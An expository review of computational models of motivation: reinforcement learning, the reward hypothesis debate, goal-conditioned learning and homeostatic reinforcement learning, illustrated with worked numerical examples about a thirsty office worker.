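# Computational models of motivation: internal goals, flexible goal selection and what the brain suggests for artificial agents

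## What a model of motivation has to explain

Motivation is whatever determines what a person or animal pursues (direction), how hard (intensity) and for how long (persistence). A computational model describes motivation precisely enough to run on a computer, so researchers can put a simulated agent in the same situation as a rat or a human volunteer and see whether it behaves the same way. Psychologists and neuroscientists build these models to understand people and animals, and some computer scientists draw on them when designing artificial agents.

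An ordinary afternoon includes most of the behavior that a model of motivation has to explain. At four o'clock, a woman is in her office with a report that was due yesterday. She missed lunch and has drunk nothing since breakfast. She answers a few easy emails, goes to the kitchen for two glasses of water, and finally starts on the report. She works for an hour and a half with hardly a pause. Then she gets hungry enough to stop, goes out for a sandwich, and resumes at the sentence where she left off. At seven she finds that she doesn't have the sales figures for one chapter, searches for them for twenty minutes, and drops the chapter.

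A model has to explain the direction of her behaviour. At four o'clock she had reason to drink, to eat and to write, and these reasons have no obvious common unit. Water is measured in millilitres and food in calories, while the report mattered because her manager would be annoyed if it was late. She pursued one aim and left the others for later instead of dividing her effort among them, so a model has to specify how the three were compared and one was chosen. It should also explain why she put off the report for so long when finishing it would have pleased her.

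A model also has to explain intensity, since two people with the same aim can put very different amounts of effort into it. Simpson and Balsam (2016), in *The Behavioral Neuroscience of Motivation*, define motivation as the energizing of behaviour in pursuit of a goal. A model that predicts which door the woman walks through, but not how briskly she walks, omits the energizing part of that definition.

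A model of motivation also has to explain persistence. While she writes, she ignores the smell of someone else's lunch and the arrival of new email, although she would have responded to both an hour earlier. She also keeps pursuing the same goal when she has to change how she pursues it. If her word processor crashes, she opens another one. So the model must include something that stays constant while her actions change.

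Her behaviour also changes abruptly with the state of her body. After the second glass she no longer wants to drink, though the tap is the same and she has learned nothing new about water. According to *Histamine and motivation*, an animal may do opposite things at different times in exactly the same setting, so a fixed link from stimulus to response is not a satisfactory model of its behaviour.

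A model of motivation has to distinguish switching away from a goal from giving it up, which is hard because the two can look the same from the outside. A person who leaves a report to eat a sandwich and then returns to it must have kept the goal in some form while eating, but an observer watching her leave could not tell this from her abandoning a chapter for good. The model also needs a rule for when a goal is complete. It is unclear, for example, whether the goal of quenching thirst is complete at the first sight of water, the first mouthful or the empty glass. In a model that learns, this choice determines when the agent registers success.

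### O'Reilly's two questions

In June 2020, Randall O'Reilly reduced this list to two questions in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*. O'Reilly is a psychologist and computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, who simulates brain circuits. He first asked whether anyone can specify the internal goals that drive people, and how those goals change over time, precisely enough to be useful in a computation. He then asked how a system driven by such goals can be flexible and open-ended enough to support the enormous range of things people do, and to adapt quickly to new situations or tasks.

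The woman's afternoon raises both questions. The first is about how her goals came, went, returned and lapsed. The second arises because nothing in human evolution prepared her to care about a quarterly report, and because she could have found water just as easily in a building she had never entered.

O'Reilly expected answers to be useful in both psychology and medicine. He thought an artificial system with human-like motivation would help people understand and improve their own. He considered the medical stakes high because, in his view, most major mental disorders can be described as disorders of motivation. He also wanted models to account for the feelings that accompany the pursuit of goals: satisfaction at reaching one, frustration when something blocks it, disappointment at having to give it up, and boredom when there is nothing worth starting. A model of the woman at seven o'clock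 should include something that functions like frustration and builds up over those twenty minutes until she stops searching.

The other field was AI, where O'Reilly wrote in 2020 that no artificial system matched human flexibility and robustness. He traced part of the gap to reinforcement learning, the framework most modellers used, whose agents typically have one overriding goal, to collect as much reward as possible. People seemed to him to be driven instead by many goals of their own making. One everyday example he gives is the two-year-old who suddenly wants some things and refuses others, with a fury out of proportion to what is at stake.

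### Six words that are easy to confuse

According to *Neuroscientific Model of Motivational Process*, motivation is practically impossible to separate clearly from drive, need, intention, desire, goal and value. The use of these terms varies across research traditions, and the table gives the senses needed for the models below.

| Term | Meaning | In the woman's afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Need | A gap between a bodily variable and the level the body requires | Her body is short of water |
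| Drive | The motivational pressure that needs produce | Thirst, which mounts until she gets up |
| Reward | The number that tells a learning agent how good the latest event was | In a simulation of her, +10 for a drink |
| Wanting | The pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts now, as distinct from the pleasure it gives | The sight of a colleague's water bottle draws her |
| Goal | An internal representation of a desired outcome that guides behaviour over time | The finished report |
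| Intention | A settled decision to act towards a goal | "I will write the next chapter as soon as I have eaten" |

A need can exist without much drive, as when someone is dehydrated but does not feel thirsty. Drive also works together with incentives, the objects outside the body that people seek. Macmillan's *6.1 General Principles of Motivation*, part of a psychology textbook, gives the example of a cafeteria queue, where people will wait for a hamburger that tastes like cardboard only if they are very hungry, but will wait for a really good one when they are less hungry.

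Goals and intentions differ mainly in their place in the sequence of an action. Morris, Grehl and colleagues (2022) divide that sequence into five phases in *On what motivates us*: weighing the options, forming an intention and planning, acting, obtaining the outcome, and evaluating it. A person can hold several possible goals in the first phase, but she forms an intention only in the second, once she has settled on one of them.

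### How reinforcement learning works

Reward is the term with the most developed mathematics. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to try different ones, including some that look unpromising, and keep track of the results.

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes an RL problem with four ingredients. States are the situations the agent can be in, and each state has a set of available actions. Transitions are the rules, possibly involving chance, by which an action leads from one state to the next. The fourth ingredient is each state's immediate worth as reward or punishment. Dolan and Dayan note that this worth depends on motivation. For example, water is worth more to someone who is thirsty. The agent's task is to find a good policy, a rule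 that assigns an action to every state.

A good policy looks beyond the next reward. Walking to the kitchen brings the woman nothing in itself and is worth doing only for the drink at the end. RL therefore scores behaviour by the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes on the next step, 9 one step later and 8.1 a step after that. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The value of a state, V, is the sum G that the agent gets on average if it starts there and follows its policy.

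The agent does not know these values at the outset and has to estimate them. A widely used method corrects the estimate after every single step. Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r. Its old estimate was V(s). It now has slightly better information, namely the reward that it actually received plus the discounted value of the place where it has arrived. The difference between the two is the prediction error:

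δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent then adds αδ to V(s), which moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new information. The learning rate α (alpha) sets what fraction of the way it moves.

A simulated office worker is thirsty every afternoon. She starts at her desk, walks to the kitchen for a reward of 0 and drinks for a reward of 10, which ends the episode. The values of the desk and the kitchen start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On the first day she learns nothing from the walk, because the kitchen still has a value of 0. The drink surprises her, with a prediction error of 10 − 0 = 10, and the kitchen's value rises to 5. On the second day the walk produces a prediction error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the desk's value rises to 2.25. The drink now surprises her less, with an error of 10 − 5 = 5, and the kitchen's value rises to 7.5. After the third day the values are 4.5 for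 the desk and 8.75 for the kitchen. If nothing changes, they settle at 9 and 10, and the prediction errors shrink to zero. The drink's value has spread back to the desk, although the agent never reasoned about the trip as a whole.

To choose between actions such as "walk to the kitchen" and "stay at the desk", an agent needs a value for each action in each state. It learns these values with the same rule. The simplest policy is to pick the action with the highest value and occasionally try another.

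### Stored values and predicted outcomes

A model-free agent chooses by consulting stored values, while a model-based agent predicts the result of each action and picks the action with the best predicted result. "Model" here means the agent's internal picture of its surroundings, not the researcher's model of the agent.

Planning and habit can produce identical behaviour for a long time. *The Mixed Instrumental Controller* gives the example of a thirsty rat in a T-shaped maze with water at the left end. A rat that plans goes left because it wants water and expects to find it there. A rat with a habit goes left because going left has led to water often enough before, and it will tend to go left even when the water is gone.

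On the fourth day, the office worker walks to the kitchen and finds the tap dry. When she reaches the kitchen, before she tries the tap, the prediction error is still positive (0.9 × 8.75 − 4.5 = 3.375), so the desk's value rises to about 6.2. She then gets 0 where she expected 8.75, and the kitchen's value falls to about 4.4. A purely model-free agent therefore starts the fifth day with a higher value for the trip than it had the day before. The desk's value starts to fall only when the agent reaches the kitchen again, because the prediction error then includes the kitchen's lower value. A model-based agent remembers that the tap is dry, predicts that the trip won't end with a drink, and looks for water elsewhere.

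A change inside the body causes the same problem. If the worker has just drunk a litre of water at a colleague's desk, the stored value for the kitchen stays high, because it summarises past trips without recording what the reward was or why it was good. The designer can make "thirsty" and "not thirsty" two separate states, each with its own values, but a model-free agent then has to learn the second set by making trips when it is not thirsty. A model-based agent predicts that the trip will lead to water and can work out what water is worth to it now.

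Prediction can take a lot of computation, because a planning agent starts from the current state and works through a tree of possible futures, with a branch for every action at every step. With three actions and ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences to compare. Looking up a stored value takes one operation, however many steps away the reward is.

Dolan and Dayan connect model-based control with goal-directed behaviour, and model-free control with habit. Psychologists in this tradition call behaviour goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and if the individual desires that outcome at the moment of choice. To test the second criterion, experimenters train an animal to work for a food, make that food unpalatable, and then measure how hard the animal works when its actions no longer deliver any food. Because the animal doesn't experience the spoiled reward during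 the test, an animal that works less from the start must be using what it knows about the outcome.

### The parts of the brain that the models refer to

Many models tie their components to particular brain structures. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors bodily variables such as hydration and energy stores and signals needs to other areas. Many models treat short bursts of activity in dopamine neurons, midbrain cells with widely branching fibres, as the brain's version of the prediction error δ. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help select actions and, in several models, goals, by letting one candidate through and holding the others back.

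The remaining areas are in the frontal part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), just above the eyes, tracks specific outcomes, such as food as distinct from water. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, holds plans for reaching an outcome. The anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), on the inner surface where the two hemispheres face each other, weighs the value of an outcome against the effort and other drawbacks of the plan. O'Reilly divides a goal into three parts and assigns them to these three areas. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is low on the same inner surface, next to the OFC, which some researchers count as part of it. Researchers link the vmPFC both to the value of outcomes and to staying with a goal already chosen.

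## The case against a single fixed reward, and the replies

Several psychologists and neuroscientists who model motivation think that standard RL describes it poorly. Their case rests on five premises:

1. Whoever builds the agent supplies its reward.
2. That reward sets a single objective.
3. The agent's stored values are predictions of that reward, so they mislead it when the objective changes.
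4. An animal's objectives change by the hour.
5. An agent that has to relearn its values after every change adapts too slowly.

If all five are true, an agent with one fixed reward is a poor model of an animal or a person.

Designers supply the reward in most RL. *Where does value come from?*, by the Oxford psychologists Juechems and Summerfield, gives the example of a researcher who trains a self-driving car by rewarding quick arrival and penalising traffic violations. In RL the environment supplies the agent's reward, whereas an animal has to generate its own, a contrast that Juechems and Summerfield call the "reward paradox". The taste of an apple, for example, reaches the brain through the senses, just as its colour does, and the brain has to work out what the taste is worth. In psychology experiments, as in RL, the researcher usually fixes the reward, states, actions and time horizon,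 while people in everyday life often choose or infer these for themselves, as Migó and Treadway point out in *What's the Goal?* (2026).

O'Reilly's main complaint is the single objective. He traces it to behaviourism, the school of psychology that treated the organism as a fairly passive recipient of rewards and punishments. He thinks the newer RL systems that play games so well have kept this narrow focus.

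The simulated office worker shows why stored values depend on the objective. She learned a value of 9 for her desk only because a drink gave a reward of 10, and that value doesn't help her find a sandwich.

Needs rise and fall during a day, but laboratory data tend to hide this. Juechems and Summerfield note that researchers typically end the session when a monkey working for sips of liquid is no longer thirsty enough to continue.

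How quickly an agent relearns depends on its design. In *Composing egocentric and allocentric maps for flexible navigation*, a simulated agent had to reach a goal among scattered obstacles, and the researchers moved both the goal and the obstacles every 1,000 episodes. After each move, the agent took many more steps to reach the goal, then fewer as it relearned. An agent with both a map of the space and a map centred on its own body recovered quickly, while one with only the map of the space took much longer. Because the obstacles moved too, the experiment does not isolate the cost of a new goal. Still, even the better agent performed poorly for a while after each move, whereas a thirsty person looking for a tap in a familiar building does not.

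### Putting the needs into the state

The best reply is that an animal's objectives can change while its reward function stays the same. The designer makes thirst part of the state, as with the office worker's "thirsty" and "not thirsty" states, and a fixed rule gives a reward of 10 for a drink in the first and 0 in the second. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) allows for this by defining the agent as only the part that makes decisions and treating everything else, including its body, as the environment. Once such an agent has learned a value for every combination of place and bodily condition, it can respond to thirst by looking up a different entry, without relearning anything.

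The drawback is the number of entries. Suppose a building has 100 places and the agent has four needs, for water, food, warmth and rest, each at one of ten levels. The needs can combine in 10,000 ways, and each combination can occur in any place, which makes 1,000,000 states. Visiting each state once, at one step per second, would take more than eleven days, and learning a value usually takes many visits. A fifth need would raise the total to ten million states.

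The agent could instead keep a separate value map for each need. The water map holds one number per place, for how much water the agent can expect to collect from there, with later water counted for less. Four maps of 100 places have 400 entries. To evaluate a place, the agent multiplies each map's entry by the current strength of the need and adds the results:

V(place) = n₁V₁(place) + n₂V₂(place) + n₃V₃(place) + n₄V₄(place)

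Suppose an agent's thirst is 8 and its hunger is 2. The corridor to the kitchen has a value of 0.9 in the water map and 0 in the food map, so it scores 8 × 0.9 = 7.2. The corridor to the canteen has a value of 0 in the water map and 0.9 in the food map, so it scores 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The agent goes to the kitchen and drinks, which reduces its thirst to 0. The scores are now 0 and 1.8, so it goes to the canteen without having to relearn anything. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model of this kind for animals, which learns separate values for rewards such as food and water and weights them by current needs.

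The 400 entries are enough only if the values of meeting different needs can be added together and the needs do not change on the way. Adding them fails when one need affects the value of meeting another, as when thirst makes dry biscuits less appealing. If needs change on the way, the weights are wrong by the time the agent arrives. On a route past two water fountains, the formula counts the second drink as if the first had not quenched any thirst. The maps also have to describe the same route. If the water map is based on turning left and the food map on turning right, a spot in the middle is valued for both water and food, although no single walk reaches both. An agent can avoid this last problem by choosing one need per trip and following only that map, but it then ignores anything else useful along the way.

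A million entries is also the worst case, for an agent that stores its values in a table and learns each one separately. A neural network can treat a thirst of 7 much like a thirst of 8, so it does not need training on every combination.

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared two kinds of simulated agent that moved around a grid containing four resources. Each agent had four internal levels that fell slightly with every step. One kind had a single network, which learned from a reward that combined all four needs. The other had four networks, each with a reward for one need. It added up the four networks' values for each action and usually took the action with the highest total.

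The single network needed a long initial period of random moves to do well. The four-network agent did as well or better with almost none, perhaps because a trip that serves one need also lets the other networks learn about new places. Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, a value the agents had never encountered. The single-network agent then controlled the other three levels less well and did not clearly recover, while the four-network agent kept them steady.

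Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable weights, so size does not explain the difference. Each of the four networks still received all four need levels as input, so the experiment supports separate rewards but does not test the 400-entry scheme. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a later version of the work, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), as evidence that separate learners are more efficient in complex environments.

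Juechems and Summerfield doubt that the reply works beyond basic needs. They find it hard to regard moods and moral attitudes as properties of the external environment, yet a hamburger is worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian. Their objection is mainly to the word "environment", because a designer can formally include any variable in the state. In practice, though, every added variable multiplies the number of states, and the designer has to know in advance which variables to add.

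Critics of RL often treat three objections as one. They say that a reward cannot express what an animal wants, that learning from a single reward is inefficient, and that RL does not explain where the reward comes from. Including the animal's needs in the state answers the first objection, at least for bodily needs, but makes learning less efficient. It also leaves the origin of the reward unexplained, because somebody still has to write the rule that a drink is worth 10 to a thirsty agent.

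### Which goals a reward can express

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Computer scientists have turned this philosophical-sounding claim into a question that they can settle by proof.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who must convey a task to a learning agent using only Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events. They proved that each of these kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

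One of their examples has only two states and two actions. It can be pictured as a walk through two rooms, each with a red door and a blue door that lead to the same place. Alice wants Bob to use a different colour in each room and doesn't mind which comes first. Say that the red and blue doors pay *a* and *b* in the first room, and *c* and *d* in the second:

- Red then blue (acceptable) pays *a* + *d*.
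- Blue then red (acceptable) pays *b* + *c*.
- Red then red (unacceptable) pays *a* + *c*.
- Blue then blue (unacceptable) pays *b* + *d*.

The rewards for the two acceptable walks add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable ones. Alice therefore cannot choose rewards that give both acceptable walks a higher total than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it only shrinks *c* and *d* by the same factor.

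She can solve the problem by adding the colour of the first door to the state. She can then reward Bob for choosing the other colour in the second room. The impossibility therefore depends on how the situation is described, and the solution is the same one that worked for thirst.

Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward, so the failures are not limited to contrived examples. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. This matters for flexibility because a designer who does not know which environment the agent will face may be unable to write a suitable reward. However, they also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment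 if one exists, and otherwise reports that there is none.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) asks which preferences a reward can capture. It treats goals as preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. On this interpretation, a Markov reward can capture such preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, and the fifth is new.

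| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Having no view on how justice compares with mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C | Tea over coffee, coffee over juice, juice over tea |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C leaves their order unchanged | Going as fast as possible while keeping average risk under a limit |
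| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Safety first, however small the risk and however great the gain |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on the event | Wanting the second door to differ in colour from the first |

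A limit on average risk can violate independence, even though it looks like a sensible goal. Suppose a self-driving taxi should be as fast as possible while keeping its average risk at 5 or below. Policy A has speed 4 and risk 4, and policy B has speed 8 and risk 8, so A is better because B breaks the limit. Now mix each policy half and half with a cautious one that has speed 1 and risk 1. The mixture with A has speed 2.5 and risk 2.5. The mixture with B has speed 4.5 and risk 4.5, which is faster and within the limit, so it is now better. Independence rules out this reversal. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints on averages can violate their axioms.

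The fifth axiom rules out Alice's preference about doors. She prefers a blue door after a red one and a red door after a blue one, so the first door reverses her preference for the next. Under the axiom, the first event can only multiply the difference in value between later options by a factor between 0 and 1, which can shrink or remove the difference but not reverse it. If the reward may depend on the entire history, the first four axioms are enough, but the agent or its designer may then need a complete memory of the past.

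*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives tests for whether a Markov reward can express goals of practical interest, including those with several objectives and those that depend on an attitude to risk. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that researchers who represent a goal by a reward should know which goals they have excluded.

None of this prevents a single reward from representing ordinary hunger and thirst, as long as the state includes them. It is less certain that a single reward can represent human goals, because experiments, many of them by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, found that people's choices depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. Bowling and colleagues reply that people may pursue a rational goal irrationally. That is a good answer for an engineer, who can write down the goal separately from the behaviour, but it is less useful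 to a psychologist, who often has to infer the goal from the behaviour.

### Is reward enough?

The reward hypothesis is about whether rewards can represent every goal. In 2021, Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, proposed the bolder "reward-is-enough" hypothesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, language and social skill, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Their example is a squirrel whose only reward is to be less hungry. To get it, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the places, and mislead rivals who might steal them.

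They also think that the choice of reward may matter little. An agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, or build a corporation to collect pebbles. If they are right, an agent with a single objective could still behave in rich and varied ways, which weakens the argument that having one objective makes it a poor model of an animal. Their evidence from working systems is narrower than the claim, consisting mainly of programs that mastered Go, chess and Atari games, and robots that learned to grip objects.

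Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an intelligent agent usually has several conflicting objectives and should receive a vector of rewards, with one number for each objective. They point out that a weighted sum of these rewards cannot capture every sensible compromise. Suppose one trip yields 10 units of food and no water, another yields 10 units of water and no food, and a third yields 4 of each. If food has weight *w* and water has weight 1 − *w*, the third trip always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. No choice of weights favours the mixed trip, although an animal that needs both food and water might well prefer it.

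The example counts against weighted sums but not against single numbers in general. A rule that scores each trip by the scarcer of the two resources gives 0, 0 and 4, so it picks the mixed trip. If that rule is turned into step-by-step rewards, the agent must track how much it has already collected, which again enlarges the state. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case with strict priorities, such as safety before everything else, which violate the continuity axiom and which no single number can represent in general.

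Their argument about efficiency is stronger. An agent that receives separate rewards for food and water can learn about both while pursuing only one, so it can adapt almost at once if its priorities change. An agent that receives only the total cannot tell which part came from food. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how much experience a reward-maximising agent would need, and they leave the design of efficient agents as an open problem, so on this point the two papers answer different questions.

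Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution selects only for reproductive success, but it has produced animals that seek food, water, company and sex, and that may not represent reproduction as a goal. They add that pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and conclude that a single signal could not combine the two. That conclusion is too strong, because a fixed rule can penalise pain heavily at every step and hunger only when it becomes severe. The biology does suggest that animals do not use a single signal, but this matters more for modelling animals than for designing machines.

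### Making the goal an input

Goal-conditioned RL is the closest thing to a standard solution to changing objectives. The agent receives its current goal as an input along with the state. It learns V(s, g), the value of being in state s when the goal is g, rather than one value per state. The reward follows a simple rule, such as 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. If each of the 100 places in the building can be a goal, the agent has 100 × 100 = 10,000 values to learn. When the goal changes from the kitchen to the copy room, the agent uses the values for the copy room and does not relearn those for the kitchen.

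The agent can also learn about several goals from one trip. If it sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the copy room by mistake, it can store the failed trip as a successful example of how to reach the copy room. If a neural network computes the values, the agent may also generalise to goals it has never practised.

In *CURIOUS* (2018), an agent used one network to pursue several kinds of goal with a simulated robot arm, and chose what to practise according to how fast it was improving. The single network outperformed a set of specialist networks, possibly because skills learned for one kind of goal helped with others. But it was also more prone to forgetting, which could get worse with more kinds of goal.

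A model-based agent can work without storing values for each goal. Zarr and Brown (2023), in *Foundations of human spatial problem solving*, built a network in which each unit represents a state and each link joins two states connected by a single action. The model learns these links by trying actions at random. When it receives a goal, the goal's unit becomes active and the activity spreads backwards along the links, weakening with distance. The model then moves to the most active neighbouring state, repeating this until it reaches the goal. The activity serves as each state's value, so a new goal produces new values for every state at once.

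Zarr and Brown tested their model and human volunteers on a treasure hunt with four locations, where they had to fetch a key and then open a chest. The key and the chest moved between trials, so a standard RL agent would have to keep unlearning the old value of each location and learning a new one. Their model avoids this, but it needs a unit for every state, so the number of units grows as quickly as the table of places and needs.

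By 2026, the idea of a goal as a state to be reached had spread from machine learning into psychology and psychiatry, but it was not the agreed definition. Migó and Treadway list it alongside several rivals, including a goal as a reward function and a goal as a policy that runs for a limited time. Language-model agents, which take their goals as written instructions, fit the first definition more loosely.

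Goal-conditioned RL leaves open who picks the goal and when to drop it. A program usually supplies the goals during training, often at random, and a person supplies them in use. A few systems, such as *CURIOUS*, choose their own goals for practice, but by a rule that the designer wrote. In the basic method, an attempt typically ends when the agent reaches the goal or uses up a fixed number of steps. By contrast, the woman in the office gave up on her missing sales figures after twenty minutes, though nobody had set her a limit.

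Migó and Treadway describe what can happen when a person does not drop a goal. Someone who wants complete certainty about a past or future event may gain some insight by thinking about it, but keeps thinking after there is nothing more to learn because the goal is still unmet. They suggest modelling the choice of goals as a competition in which the winning goal brings its own reward function, policies and stopping rule. This proposal is not yet a working model.

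### Where the reward comes from

One answer to the reward paradox is that the reward function evolved. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for needs such as hunger and fatigue, which the hypothalamus signals to the dopamine neurons. It is less convincing as an explanation of why people find Sudoku rewarding. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, note that people spend scarce time and effort on puzzles and races that have little to do with survival, and that such pursuits are too varied for evolution to have supplied a reward for each. They add that RL can easily include a reward for finishing a Sudoku but does not explain where that reward comes from.

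Engineers face a version of the same problem. *Intrinsically Motivated Exploration of Learned Goal Spaces* gives the example of a robot among unfamiliar objects, only some of which it can grasp. An experimenter who doesn't know what the robot can achieve will have trouble deciding what to reward. Many designers have added rewards for novelty or for learning itself. In most of the systems that Juechems and Summerfield reviewed, these only supplemented an external reward.

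Leaving goals out of a model can also lead researchers to misinterpret experiments. Migó and Treadway compare a volunteer who tries to win as much as possible with another who mainly wants to avoid errors or embarrassment. A model that assumes both want to win may attribute the second volunteer's choices to a fault in learning, even though that person learns normally and has a different goal. Migó and Treadway suggest that this could partly explain why studies of learning in depression and anxiety have given inconsistent results.

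Molinaro and Collins propose treating the choice of a goal like any other choice. Each possible goal has a value, which a person can learn from experience, work out by planning or pick up from what other people pursue. They acknowledge this is somewhat circular, because a goal's value depends on rewards, and what counts as rewarding depends on the goal.

Juechems and Summerfield face a related circularity. They propose defining reward as progress towards a desired state, so that nothing outside the agent has to assign it. But if reward is progress towards a goal, an agent cannot also choose its goals for the reward they bring. They suggest that people derive some goals from simpler ones and adopt others from friends or advertising, but admit that they do not know how the brain computes a goal such as becoming a lawyer. Thirst avoids the circularity because the water level the body maintains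 is innate.

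## Needs: reward as a return to a bodily set point

In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that an event is rewarding if it reduces a drive. On this theory, food rewards a hungry rat because it brings the rat's energy stores closer to the level its body requires. The theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. It explains where reward comes from, at least for bodily needs, because the animal's body determines what counts as good.

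Several findings counted against the theory that reward comes from reducing a drive. Animals often eat and drink before they have any detectable shortage. People work for money, which reduces no drive by itself, and animals seek out saccharin, which contains no calories. Food can also meet a need without being rewarding. In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), Keramati and Gutkin describe rats that quickly learned to run down an alley for a drink of milk, but not for milk delivered straight into the stomach. The paper also criticizes older models of bodily regulation for assuming that a hungry animal already knows how to get food.

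### Need as a distance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined Hull's idea with RL. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood glucose within narrow limits. In their model, the animal's internal state is a point H in a space with one dimension for each of these variables, and the set point H* is the ideal position. The drive measures how far apart the two are:

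D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the variables, and the constants n and m determine the shape of the function. If an outcome such as a meal changes the internal state by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

An outcome that moves the animal away from its set point has a negative reward, so it is a punishment. A standard RL algorithm can learn from r just as it would from a reward a designer wrote.

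With m = n = 2, the drive is the straight-line distance between the animal's current state and its set point. An animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water has a drive of √(9 + 16) = 5. A full meal removes the food deficit and reduces the drive to 4, which gives a reward of 1. If the animal instead drinks enough to remove the water deficit, the drive falls to 3 and the reward is 2.

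| Order | Drive after each step | Rewards | Total | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat, then drink | 4, then 0 | 1, then 4 | 5 | 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 |
| Drink, then eat | 3, then 0 | 2, then 3 | 5 | 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 |

Without discounting, the order makes no difference. With discounting, the animal does better to drink first, because that removes more of its drive sooner.

The meal is worth 1 to the animal when it is thirsty and 3 after it has had a drink. One need therefore reduces the value of meeting another, and adding up value maps does not capture this effect. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger inhibited sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus. How an animal settles a conflict between hunger and thirst is harder to explain, because it also has to pursue one need long enough to make progress.

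### Why maximising reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin's main theorem is that a policy that maximises the discounted sum of rewards also minimises the discounted sum of drives. Suppose the drive starts at D₀ and passes through D₁, D₂ and so on until it reaches 0. Each reward is the difference between one drive and the next, so the total is:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

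D₁ appears twice, once subtracted and once added back at a discount, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. The same happens to every later drive, so the total simplifies to:

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change D₀, the drive it starts with, so it can raise its total reward only by reducing the sum in the last bracket, which is its discounted deviation from the set point. In the example, that sum is 4 if the animal eats first and 3 if it drinks first. The total reward is therefore 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.6 if it eats first and 5 − 0.1 × 3 = 4.7 if it drinks first, as in the table.

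If γ = 1, the factor (1 − γ) is zero and the animal earns the same total reward by every route to the set point. It could let its drive rise from 5 to 50 and then recover fully, losing 45 and gaining 50. Its total would be 5, the same as if it had eaten and drunk immediately. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable, and offer this as an explanation of why they do.

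That explanation is weaker than the theorem, because discounting is necessary here only because the model rewards *changes* in drive. If the animal instead received a penalty equal to its current drive at every step, it would prefer to drink first even without discounting, since its penalties would total 3 instead of 4. There may still be practical reasons to reward changes. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, 2021) compared several homeostatic rewards in agents that learned with neural networks, and the change in drive performed best.

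The 2014 proof covers only routes that end at the set point, although a living body never stays there for long. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for continuous time that doesn't need this condition, provided the bodily variables stay within bounds. Its simulated agent had two internal resources that ran down even when it did nothing, and it also grew tired and sleepy. The agent started with no knowledge of its body or surroundings, but by about 14,000 steps it was walking directly to the resources and keeping both levels near their set points.

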